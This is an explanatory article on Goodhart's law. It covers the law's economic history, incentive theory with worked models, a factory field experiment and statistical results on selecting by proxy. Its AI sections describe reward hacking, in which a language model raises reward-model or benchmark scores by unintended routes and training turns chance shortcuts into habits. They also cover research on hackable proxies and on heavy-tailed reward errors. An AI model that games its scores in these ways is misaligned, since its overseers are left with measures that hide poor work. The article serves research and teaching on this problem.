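# Goodhart's law when the real output cannot be observed

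## When the overseer cannot see the real output

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistic tends to lose its meaning once someone uses it to control the people or processes behind it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. Writers now apply it to school tests, police records, factory plans and AI training. The effect is strongest when whoever sets the target cannot directly observe the result.

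Suppose a ministry sets a steelworks a target of 100,000 tonnes for the year and pays the manager a bonus for reaching it. A weighbridge records the steel's weight, so the ministry knows the tonnage the same evening. But the engineering firm that buys the steel may not discover that it is poor until months later, when axles start to crack and the ministry has already paid the bonus. The manager can produce more tonnes by hurrying the melt and skipping the tests, and the ministry's books won't show that the steel is worse.

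The ministry is the *overseer*, whoever sets the target and rewards the result, and the manager is the *producer*. The *true output* is what the ministry wants, which is a large quantity of sound steel. Tonnage is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for true output, and it became a *target* when the ministry attached a bonus to it. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly the bonus, or the fear of missing it, drives tonnage up. The overseer can also be a company rating its staff, or a laboratory training an AI system, which is then the producer.

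### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, and the Bank soon asked him to find out whether the demand for money, meaning how much money people would hold, could be predicted from incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked quite stable. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the Bank used this finding as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending and relying on interest rates instead. In his 1975 paper, reprinted as Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*, he calls the experience that followed this 1971 change "troublesome and at times unhappy".

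The Bank's preferred measure was £M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits. In 1972 and 1973 it grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and its relationship with them broke down within a couple of years after Goodhart estimated it. Critics blamed loose policy. Goodhart puts much of the blame on the change of regime, because banks that were now free to compete offered such high rates on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed. The relationship for M1, a narrower measure, held. Goodhart noticed that some such relationship broke down in most developed countries in these years, and that the worst failure was almost always in the central bank's preferred measure.

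Goodhart turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces the original wording: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure is placed on it "for control purposes". Goodhart's 1997 retelling omits "tend to", which makes the claim much stronger. The footnote predates Britain's first published monetary targets, which came in 1976. The banks were seeking market share, and £M3 lost its meaning as a by-product, without anyone necessarily cheating.

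The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry on open scholarship, places it on page 308. Strathern was restating Keith Hoskin, who had written much the same thing the year before.

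The American social scientist Donald T. Campbell warned earlier than any of them, in *Reforms as Experiments* (Campbell, 1969), that reliance on social indicators "will tend to make the indicators themselves the goal of social action". His fuller statement, now known as Campbell's law, comes from a mid-1970s paper reprinted in a journal as Campbell (2011). The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, he wrote, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and "the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt the social processes" that it should monitor. Campbell's law therefore covers damage to both the indicator and the work it monitors, while Goodhart's footnote covers only the indicator. Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal.

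Manheim and Garrabrant think that Campbell arguably had the idea before Goodhart, and that others have stretched Goodhart's law so far that its meaning may have become ambiguous. They distinguish several mechanisms that share the name.

### Four reasons why output goes unseen

Sometimes checking costs too much. The ministry would have to pay for a laboratory and a staff of metallurgists in every steelworks. The Soviet defence ministry did station inspectors with its suppliers, and it had more than 20,000 of them by 1940. Overseers usually economize, and *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes the temptation to choose whatever is easy to measure. Its example is a programmer's work, where counting lines of code is easier than judging how well the code performs.

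In other cases the result arrives too late for the overseer to use. Education is supposed to prepare people for future jobs and perhaps make them more satisfied with their lives, but nobody can measure that at the end of term. Schools and colleges can measure grades and completion rates by then, but Manheim describes these as poorly correlated with the long-term results.

An overseer may also lack the skill to judge the output. An official who knows no metallurgy can examine a piece of bad steel without realising it is bad. Extra money helps only if it pays for someone else to judge the steel, and then the official has to decide whether that person is competent.

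An overseer may see a defect but be unable to prove it. Economists call something *observable* if the overseer can see it, and *verifiable* if the overseer can also demonstrate it to a third party such as a court. *Contracting for Quality under a Dictator* (Harrison and Markevich, 2008) uses this distinction to study Soviet arms purchasing. It borrows two terms from the contract theorists Oliver Hart and John Moore. *Perfunctory* performance keeps to the letter of a contract, while *consummate* performance keeps to its spirit, and a court can enforce only the perfunctory kind. In the paper's model, a factory with a contract for, say, 500 good tanks quietly substitutes poor tanks for some of them. The army knows that the factory is cheating it. The dictator wants good tanks as much as the army does, but can verify only that 500 tanks were delivered and so has no grounds to intervene.

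The remedy depends on the obstacle. A larger inspection budget helps when inspection is too expensive, but not when the result is ten years away. An army that already knows its tanks are poor gains little from inspecting them again unless it also gets the authority to refuse them.

Two older classifications show how common these situations are. James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, sorted government agencies in *Bureaucracy* (1989) by whether managers can see what their staff do all day, which he called outputs, and whether they can see what comes of it, which he called outcomes. (His "outcomes" are the nearer match to true output.)

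| Wilson's type | Can managers see the work? | Can they see the results? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Tax collection |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Workplace safety inspection |
| Craft | No | Yes | An army at war |
| Coping | No | No | Schools, police patrols |

The management scholar William Ouchi argued in 1979 that the kind of control that suits an organization depends on what its managers can measure and understand. If they can measure the output, they can pay for it. If they can't, but they understand how the work produces its result, they can check that workers follow the right steps. If they can do neither, as in a research laboratory, Ouchi thought that organizations fall back on "clan control", which means choosing people carefully and instilling shared norms until they want what the organization wants.

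Numerical targets suit work whose output managers can measure. Overseers also set them when they can't measure the output, and the targets then apply to whatever they can count. Campbell cites an employment office where the sociologist Peter Blau had observed the staff at work. When managers rated the staff on the number of cases handled, the interviews became quick and ineffective. When managers rated them on the number of people placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help.

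### Why nothing prompts a correction

Goodhart's monetary example was a mild case in one respect. The Bank of England had figures for incomes, prices and interest rates as well as £M3, so anyone who compared them could see the relationship between them break down. Towards the end of 1973 the authorities limited the growth of interest-bearing deposits, and the growth of £M3 slowed rapidly.

The ministry with the steelworks has only tonnage figures. If tonnage no longer reflects quality, the figures still look just like those of a works that is doing well. They may look better, since the effort that used to go into quality now goes into tonnage. So the ministry pays the bonus, promotes the manager and perhaps sends people from other works to learn the method. Each step is a sensible response to the only evidence it has, and each makes the problem worse. An ordinary mistake shows up in the records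 sooner or later, but this one doesn't because nobody records quality.

Better measurement can look like failure. When Orlando Wilson reorganized the Chicago police, he also reformed its record-keeping, and reported petty larcenies rose sharply. Campbell had two reasons to doubt that theft itself had suddenly increased. The older records lacked the upward trend he would have expected over those years, which suggested that patrolmen had been leaving out complaints, and the number of murders hardly changed. Wilson had predicted the jump, but an administrator who had not would have had to explain it, and many would prefer not to reform the records.

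Overseers have their own reasons not to look closely for manipulation. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account in Goodhart's voice that a central-banking blog reposted without a byline, points out that authorities who have set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may not act on manipulation they notice.

When the truth does come out, it tends to come from someone who can observe the work independently. An experimental school programme in Texarkana paid private contractors according to how much each pupil's test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to particular questions on the final test. Nobody could have discovered this from the scores alone, since those were what the contractors were raising. Campbell credits an outside evaluator with the discovery. In a similar later scheme in Seattle, the teachers' union acted as the watchdog.

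### How AI systems are trained and tested on scores

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, each answer receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. People cannot read millions of answers, so the laboratory collects human judgements on a sample, often as choices between two answers, and trains a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict them. Its predictions serve as the scores. For some tasks the laboratory can instead use an automatic check, called a *verifier*, such as a set of unit tests (which run a program and compare the result with the expected one), a rubric, or another model acting as judge. *Benchmarks* are fixed sets of tasks that developers and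 outsiders use to score and compare finished systems. A benchmark can become a target even if it is never used in training, because developers who choose between versions of a model by benchmark score are selecting for that score. *Reward hacking* means scoring well, in training or in a test, by a route that the designers did not intend.

Training a model closely parallels the steelworks, with the laboratory as the overseer and the model as the producer. A rater may not have time to check a long answer or may be unable to follow a proof, and a fault in a program may appear only after months of use. But a steelworks manager has to think of a shortcut and decide to take it, while the training algorithm reinforces whatever scored well. A shortcut that the model produces once by chance can therefore become regular behavior without anything like an intention to cheat.

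### The objection that every measure is a proxy

Nobody measures health or education directly; people measure step counts and test scores. If every measure is a proxy, Goodhart's law seems to rule out all measurement, which would be absurd. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts much of this objection, noting that proxies let people make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure, but asks when maximizing a proxy does harm.

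How far an indicator can be trusted depends partly on how much pressure there is to distort it. Campbell thought that achievement tests may well be valuable indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose this value when the scores become the goal. He also noted that people trusted Chicago's census more than its vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. He thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs and money, while the census had decided very little until shortly before he wrote.

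The harm a proxy does depends on both the pressure to raise the score and what the producer gives up to raise it. Neth uses a model by the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in which the true value depends on several features of the world, the proxy covers only some of them, and resources are limited. In one of his examples, the true value is x + 2y, the proxy is y alone, and x + y cannot exceed 5. Putting everything into y also maximizes the true value, so an overseer could reward y as strongly as they liked without reducing the true value.

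Another of his examples works differently. The true value is x + y, the proxy is x, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each further unit of either feature uses twice as much of the limit as the one before. Here x can stand for tonnage and y for quality. The works can reach a total of at most 6.64, with about 3.32 of each. If it maximizes x alone, it ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero, for a total of 4.25. That is a slight improvement if it began with 2 of each, for a total of 4, but a loss if it began with 3 of each, for a total of 6. In both cases the overseer sees only x, which rises to 4.25.

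## Incentive theory: effort moves to what is counted

In Neth's example, the works increases tonnage by giving up quality, because both draw on the same limited resources. Economists who study incentives add a producer who responds to pay and decides how to divide effort. They call the overseer the *principal* and the producer the *agent*. They ask what the agent will do under a given reward, and which reward the principal should therefore offer.

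The management scholar Steven Kerr described the problem without mathematics in a 1975 article, later updated and reprinted as Kerr (1995), *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*. Kerr thought it hardly controversial that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or at least pretend to, often neglecting almost everything else. The blog post *on folly of universities* (Shanbhag, 2013) highlights Kerr's example of university teachers. Society hopes that they will not neglect their teaching, but rewards them almost entirely for research and publications.

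Kerr called this a folly. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that it can be a sensible policy, since organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals. That defence works only if something other than the reward motivates people to pursue the unrewarded goal, such as a lecturer's own wish to teach well.

### Why a larger bonus can reduce true output

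*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduced the model that economists now use for jobs with several tasks. The paper begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop creative thinking and written expression in favor of the basic skills on the test, and said a fixed wage would be better. Both predictions could be right, so the question is how much the loss of untested skills offsets the gain from harder work.

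A small example shows how this can go. A producer chooses an amount of effort *a* to put into quantity and an amount *c* to put into quality. The overseer counts *a* and pays *b* for each unit. Nobody pays for quality, but the producer takes some pride in it, worth 1 per unit of *c*. The effort costs the producer a²/2 + c²/2 + ac/2, so the producer chooses *a* and *c* to make the following as large as possible:

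ba + c − a²/2 − c²/2 − ac/2

The final term means that the more effort the producer puts into one part, the more tiring extra effort on the other becomes.

The producer adds each kind of effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. For quantity this happens when b = a + c/2, and for quality when 1 = c + a/2. Solving these gives a = (4b − 2)/3 and c = (4 − 2b)/3, for any bonus between 0.5 and 2. True output is *a* times *c*, so it is zero if the goods are worthless or if none are made.

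| Bonus *b* | Quantity effort *a* | Quality effort *c* | True output *a × c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

True output peaks at a bonus of 1.25, but the overseer sees only the count, *a*, and cannot identify the peak from it. The count rises with the bonus throughout the table and keeps rising beyond a bonus of 2. It doubles when the bonus goes from 1 to 1.5, although true output is the same at both bonuses.

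The fall in true output depends on two assumptions, that effort on one part makes the other harder and that the goods need both. Without the ac/2 term, the producer would set *a* equal to *b* and keep *c* at 1, so true output would equal the bonus and never fall. If true output were *a* plus *c* instead of *a* times *c*, it would be (2b + 2)/3 over the same range, which also keeps rising because the added quantity outweighs the lost quality. The result also depends on the producer's pride, because someone who cared nothing for quality would set *c* to zero at every bonus, and true output would always be zero.

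The two kinds of effort can also help each other. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-level thinking, the case for rewarding test scores becomes stronger. So opponents of test-based pay must show both that tests leave out parts of teaching and that those parts compete with the tested ones for the teacher's effort.

The bonus of 1.25 gives the most true output, but it ignores what the effort costs the producer, which the overseer eventually has to cover in pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom include that cost. If the overseer can count quantity without error, their rule for the best bonus is:

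b = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value to the overseer of a little more quantity effort, and B₂ is the value of a little more quality effort. The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much quality effort the producer drops for each extra unit of quantity effort, which is one half in the example. So the bonus should equal the value of the extra quantity minus the value of the quality it displaces, which is 5/7, or about 0.71, in the example. If quality is valuable enough, the best bonus can be negative. Random errors in the count also lower the best bonus, because they make the producer's pay depend partly on luck, and a cautious producer wants compensation for that.

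The rule is hard to apply when an overseer most needs it, because someone who can't see quality can't easily tell how much a bonus reduces it.

### A measure that is right on average

In 1992, the economist George Baker described a different fault, which can arise even when there is only one kind of effort. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) give a simple version of his model in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*. The worker's effort is equally valuable every day, but the measure responds strongly to it on some days and weakly on others. Only the worker knows which kind of day it is.

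Suppose a repair shop pays its mechanic for each job completed. On an easy day, a little more effort finishes several jobs. On a hard day, the same effort goes into one obscure fault, though it is worth just as much to the customers. If easy and hard days are equally common, and the count responds to effort at 1.5 times its average rate on easy days and 0.5 times on hard days, the count is correct on average. But if the shop pays the full average value of the work, the mechanic does 50% more than is ideal on easy days and 50% less on hard days. Because each extra hour is more tiring than the last, the extra work on easy days adds more fatigue than the mechanic avoids by working less on hard days.

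In the model, the best bonus, as a share of that full value, is 1/(1 + V), where V is the variance of the measure's response to effort around an average of 1. For the mechanic, V is 0.25, so the best bonus is 0.8. If V were 1, the best bonus would be 0.5, and a full bonus would leave no net gain because the cost of the badly timed effort would equal the value of the work. An overseer who compares the measure with true output over a year may find that the two agree on average and still be paying for effort at the wrong times.

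Baker and colleagues collected three cases in which employees raised the measure at their firm's expense. The food company Heinz paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year, so a good year raised the next year's target, much as it did under Soviet planning. The managers produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying early for services not yet received. The credit-report firm Dun & Bradstreet paid its salespeople commission only when a customer bought a larger subscription than in the previous year. In 1989 the firm faced lawsuits alleging that its salespeople had deceived customers by overstating their usage. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorized, and mechanics talked customers into unnecessary repairs. Short-run profits rose at both Dun & Bradstreet and Sears. The harm came to light at Dun &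 Bradstreet through the lawsuits, and at Sears when California officials prepared to close its repair business across the state.

### The theory's remedies and what they cost

An overseer who can inspect even a random sample of the output can tie some of the reward to quality. The remedies below are mainly for overseers who can't inspect the output, or who can't prove what they find.

The simplest remedy is to keep the bonus small, which limits the distortion but also leads the producer to do less work. In Baker's model with V at 1, the best bonus yields half the net value that a perfect measure would.

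Holmstrom and Milgrom show when the overseer should pay no bonus at all. In their example, a builder remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with neither is worthless. They assume that both kinds of work tire the builder equally and that, on fixed pay, the builder will willingly do a certain amount of work and divide it as the owner likes. Even a small bonus for speed then makes the builder put all their effort into speed, so fixed pay is best for the owner, however accurately time can be measured.

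This result is more extreme than the table because the builder can switch freely between the two kinds of work, while the producer in the table finds each further cut in quality harder to accept. It also depends on the builder's willingness to work without a bonus, whereas the producer in the table cares only about quality and would make nothing without one. Fixed pay suits people who will do a reasonable mix of work without a reward, but it gives up the extra effort a bonus would have drawn from them. Overseers often add rules to make up for that. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain much of the rigidity of bureaucracies this way, since an employer that can't reward the main task can still forbid distractions.

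They think this helps to explain why homeowners rarely put penalties for lateness into remodeling contracts, while commercial builders, whose buyers can specify and monitor quality, often accept them. They concede that homeowners' repeated design changes are another plausible explanation. Prendergast (1999), surveying research on incentives in firms, generalizes the idea, predicting that employers will typically not use explicit performance contracts for complex jobs.

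Employers can also split the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that one worker should do the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another should do the rest, with weak ones. For example, one person can run a machine for a piece rate while someone else maintains it. The two workers end up with very different jobs and pay schemes, even if they started out identical. But some tasks can't be separated. The person who makes an axle decides both how fast and how carefully to work, so an employer can't assign speed and care to different people.

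A related solution is to let the producer own the long-run result. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90 percent of their restaurant's sales revenue before their own costs, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus on sales or profits. An owner loses money if the business gets a bad reputation, so strong rewards for current sales are less dangerous. The owner also bears the risk that the business fails for reasons beyond their control.

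Finally, a supervisor can judge the work and pay a discretionary bonus. Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, is famous for its piece rates, but Baker and colleagues report that in a typical year half of a worker's pay came from a bonus based on management's view of qualities such as cooperation and dependability.

Such a bonus is only a promise, because no court can check whether the worker deserved it. The firm saves money today by claiming that the work was poor, and loses the workers' trust from then on. In the model of Baker and colleagues, it keeps its word only if:

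extra profit per year from being trusted ≥ *r* × the bonus

where *r* is the rate at which the firm discounts future profit. A firm that expects to close soon, or that values next year's profit very little, can't credibly promise much.

A better objective measure can undermine this arrangement. If the measure is nearly good enough on its own, the firm has little to lose by breaking its promise, and workers who understand this won't believe the promise. With an 8 percent discount rate and the paper's other illustrative values, no discretionary bonus is credible unless V is above about 0.92. But if the objective measure is too poor to keep the firm in business on its own, improving it makes the firm's relationship with its workers more profitable, so the firm has more to lose by cheating and can promise a larger bonus.

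The model assumes that the supervisor sees what the worker contributed but can't prove it. Appraisal would therefore help the army that knew its tanks were poor, if it controlled the factory's bonus, but not an official who can't tell good steel from bad.

### A secret inspection in Chinese factories

Comparing firms that chose their own pay schemes gives weak evidence for the theory, since the firms also differ in many other ways. A proper test has to change the bonus and then measure the quality that managers don't see. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, ran such a test in five firms in Fujian, China, between 2009 and 2012, with 126 workers who did not know they were in an experiment.

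The workers did simple jobs such as packing wall clocks and wedging components into clock modules. Managers recorded how many units each person finished, but they inspected at most 5 percent of the goods and did not record who had made the faulty ones. The researchers hired inspectors to check everything the workers produced, either out of the workers' sight or after they had gone home, and to count each person's defects for every hour. The defect rate is the number of mistakes a worker made divided by the number the worker could have made.

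Each session began with a normal period of work. The researchers then chose half the workers at random to receive a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. The rest got a letter that only thanked them for their hard work. In the next round, usually the following day, the groups swapped. In one clock factory, where workers averaged 597 units an hour, the target was 700 and each unit above it earned 0.2 yuan. Across the experiment, bonuses came to about 40 percent of base pay.

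If workers did not trade quality for quantity, the inspectors would have found the same defect rate with the bonus as with the thank-you letter, even as output rose. Among workers whose normal pay was a flat hourly wage, they found a higher one:

| Normal pay | Defects before the letters | With thank-you letter | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat hourly wage | 1.90% | 2.37% | 3.16% |
| Piece rate | 0.13% | 0.12% | 0.13% |

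The paper estimates that the bonus raised the flat-wage workers' hourly output by about 29 percent compared with the thank-you letter. It also reports a 97 percent rise in these workers' defect rate over the initial period, but that figure needs caution because it comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate. About a quarter of all the hourly records had no defects, so the regression required adding a tiny number to each before taking logarithms. The raw defect rate was about a third higher with the bonus than with the thank-you letter, and about two thirds higher than in the initial period.

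Workers could speed up without making more mistakes. The thank-you letter alone raised output among flat-wage workers by about a fifth, and the regression, which compares each worker with their own earlier record, showed no accompanying change in defects. Quality fell clearly only when workers earned money for the extra units.

The piece-rate workers' defect rate showed no clear increase, but their output rose by less than 4 percent, so there was little extra quantity that could have reduced quality. Hong and colleagues suggest that these workers were already working near their limit. The two kinds of base pay were also not assigned at random. The piece-rate workers did different tasks in different firms, and made far fewer mistakes to begin with. The published version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), accordingly claims a statistically significant loss of quality only for workers on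 flat pay.

Even after subtracting defects, the factories produced more with the bonus, because quantity rose much more than quality fell. These jobs were closer to the version of the example in which quantity and quality add up than to the one in which they multiply. The result could be different for a product where one hidden fault does great damage. The bonus also lasted only about a day, which was too short for workers to learn new shortcuts or for managers to hear customer complaints.

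Hong and colleagues think earlier studies found weaker trade-offs, or none, largely because managers could usually observe quality. Two of them had previously tested a quantity bonus in one of the five Chinese factories, on tasks whose quality managers could observe, and found no loss of quality. A well-known study looked at a company that paid workers for each car windshield they fitted but made them replace badly fitted ones at their own expense. Another experiment paid academic referees to send in their reports on time. The journal's editor knew who the referees were, and their recommendations to the editor were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to the authors became slightly shorter.

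## Statistical theory: what selecting on a proxy does to the goal

The factory workers in Fujian changed how they worked because of a bonus. A proxy can also mislead an overseer when nobody changes their behavior, because choosing the highest scorers partly means choosing those the proxy overrates. Statisticians and computer scientists have worked out how large this effect is and when it cancels the benefit of selecting.

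### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant call the simplest mechanism *regressional*. If an employer hires the applicant with the best test score, that applicant is probably able but was probably also lucky on the day, so will tend to do worse in the job than the score suggests. They think no inexact measure can avoid this.

The *extremal* mechanism appears when selection reaches cases unlike those where people observed the proxy working. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so its readings predict damage well on ordinary days but badly in the worst storms.

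In the *causal* mechanism, the overseer's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. A planner who uses wind measurements to decide where to put windmills may build so many in one place that they slow the wind.

The *adversarial* mechanism involves someone else with different aims. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

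Only the adversarial mechanism requires a producer who responds to the measure. Regressional and extremal failures require only selection, and causal failures require only an overseer who intervenes. An overseer who replaces every self-interested producer with a conscientious one therefore still has these three problems. The word "adversarial" is a little misleading, since the Fujian workers belong in the adversarial category but meant no harm.

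### Picking the best of 1,000

Suppose a laboratory generates 1,000 answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the answer's true quality plus an error. Quality and error each follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They are independent, so knowing an answer's quality doesn't help predict its error.

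The variances of quality and error add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the best score is about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. Since quality and error vary equally, each contributes half of a high score on average, and the quality of the laboratory's top scorer is about 2.3.

| Number of answers | Best score | Quality of the answer chosen | Best quality available |
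|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The gap between score and quality widens as the laboratory selects harder, but quality also keeps rising. The laboratory will overestimate the quality of the answer it picks, but its only reason to stop generating more answers is the cost.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this outcome benign. They give a formula for the share of a high score that is quality when both parts are normal:

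(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here *a* is the variance of quality, *b* is the variance of the error, and *c* is the covariance of quality and error, which is zero if the two are independent. In that case, the share is one half when *a* and *b* are both 1, and three quarters when *a* is 3 and *b* is 1.

### When very large errors are more common

In a standard normal distribution, an error above 6 occurs about once in a billion draws. Some quantities, such as financial returns, have *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme values are far more common. Under one kind of power law, for example, an error twice as large is an eighth as common, whatever the starting size.

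*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows how much this matters. In one of its cases, quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the error is independent of quality and follows a power law. The table below gives an example of this case, in which the error is always at least 0.1 and exceeds any larger value *x* with probability (0.1/x)³.

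| Lowest score kept | Share of candidates kept | Their average quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | Half | 0.75 |
| 1.05 | 1 in 10 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 560 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 in 14,400 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1 in 850,000 | 0.53 |

Across all the candidates, score and quality have a correlation of 0.96, which most overseers would be happy with. Average quality among the chosen candidates peaks when the overseer keeps roughly the top 8 percent by score. Stricter selection lowers it, and in the limit the chosen candidates are no better than ones picked at random.

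The reason is that quality can't exceed 1, so any candidate needs a large error to score 3. Among the candidates who pass, the worse ones even tend to score higher. A candidate of quality 1 needs an error of at least 2 to pass, and one of quality 0 needs at least 3. With this power law, errors above a threshold average 1.5 times that threshold. So passing candidates of quality 1 score 4 on average, and those of quality 0 score 4.5.

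El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for errors like these. With a correlation of 0.9, an overseer should keep at least about half of the candidates, and with 0.99, at least 14 percent. Safely picking the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is cautious. In the example above, it would stop at 30 percent, although quality keeps rising until about 8 percent. They also find that if quality has a heavier tail than the error, the score becomes an excellent guide to quality among the highest-scoring candidates. A laboratory looking for rare brilliant answers may therefore do well with a proxy that makes some large mistakes.

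*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general version. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the candidates above a threshold falls back to the average of all candidates as the threshold rises. If the independent error instead has a light enough tail, average quality rises without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit.

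If the proxy's errors are independent of true quality, strict selection can end up no better than random choice, but it can't do worse on average, because a better candidate always needs a smaller error in its favor to pass.

### When the error depends on quality

The expected quality of selected candidates can fall below the average if bad candidates are more likely to get large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of quality, but a heavier tail for worse candidates. As the threshold rises, the expected quality of the candidates above it falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi have a similar example in which quality falls to its minimum.

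The tails need not be heavy. In the steelworks, hurrying the melt raises the tonnage and spoils the steel, so the proxy overrates the manager most when the steel is worst. In the formula for normal distributions, that makes *c* negative. If quality has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4 and *c* is −1.5, the share comes to −0.25, so each extra point of score goes with a quarter of a point less quality. (Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude this possibility by assuming that quality varies more than the error.)

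A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows that selecting on a measure can give a poor result even when the measure correlates well with the goal. They modelled a system that recommends content to a user, whose tastes drift toward what they have already seen. The measure underestimated this drift. Because the researchers wrote the formulas for both the measure and the goal, they could calculate both for 100,000 versions of the system, and found a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measured score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real recommendation systems.

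Kwa and colleagues tested whether the reward models that laboratories use to train AI systems have heavy-tailed errors. They used two open reward models to score tens of thousands of texts, some random strings and some written by a language model. Most of the results looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. This is only indirect evidence, because they measured the tail of the scores rather than of the errors.

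If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, optimizing harder should keep improving quality. But in AI training experiments where the true score is known, researchers have seen that score fall under harder optimization. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent in practice, though they allow that a more powerful search might still find heavy tails. So this result probably doesn't apply to real training, even if the errors are light-tailed.

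Kwa and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't assume independence. Developers usually penalize a model during training for moving too far from its original behavior. If the scores are heavy-tailed, some models can earn a very high average score with almost no penalty by occasionally producing an answer with an extremely high score. Such a model may be no more useful than the original. The proof shows that these models exist, but not that training would find one, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it usually would.

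### Is any proxy safe to maximize?

An overseer might hope for a proxy that never misleads, however hard anyone optimizes for it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this idea by calling a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. A *policy* is a rule, possibly with an element of chance, for what an AI system does in each situation.

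One of their examples is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1 but rewards it only for the attic. The proxy is hackable because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more to the owner. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, as long as the robot's only choice for each room is to clean it or not. This is because the reward leaves out only one room, which is worth no more than either of the rewarded rooms.

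This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic at random half the time. The first earns a higher proxy reward (1, against an average of 0.5), but the second is worth more to the owner (an average of 1.5, against 1).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies in the same order as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy and so gives no guidance. The proof relies on blending policies in any proportion. If the relative value of two improvements differs even slightly between the two rewards, switching to some blend will raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum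 doesn't change this result. If the set of policies is finite, though, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

The theorem is relevant to language models because they choose their words partly at random, although Skalse and colleagues prove it only for environments with finitely many states and actions. It also sets a very demanding standard, since a proxy counts as hackable even if its only flaw is that it fails to reward some very good behavior. Skalse and colleagues remark that a dishwashing reward would rank a solution to climate change too low, but that this hardly matters because a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find one. They stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking.

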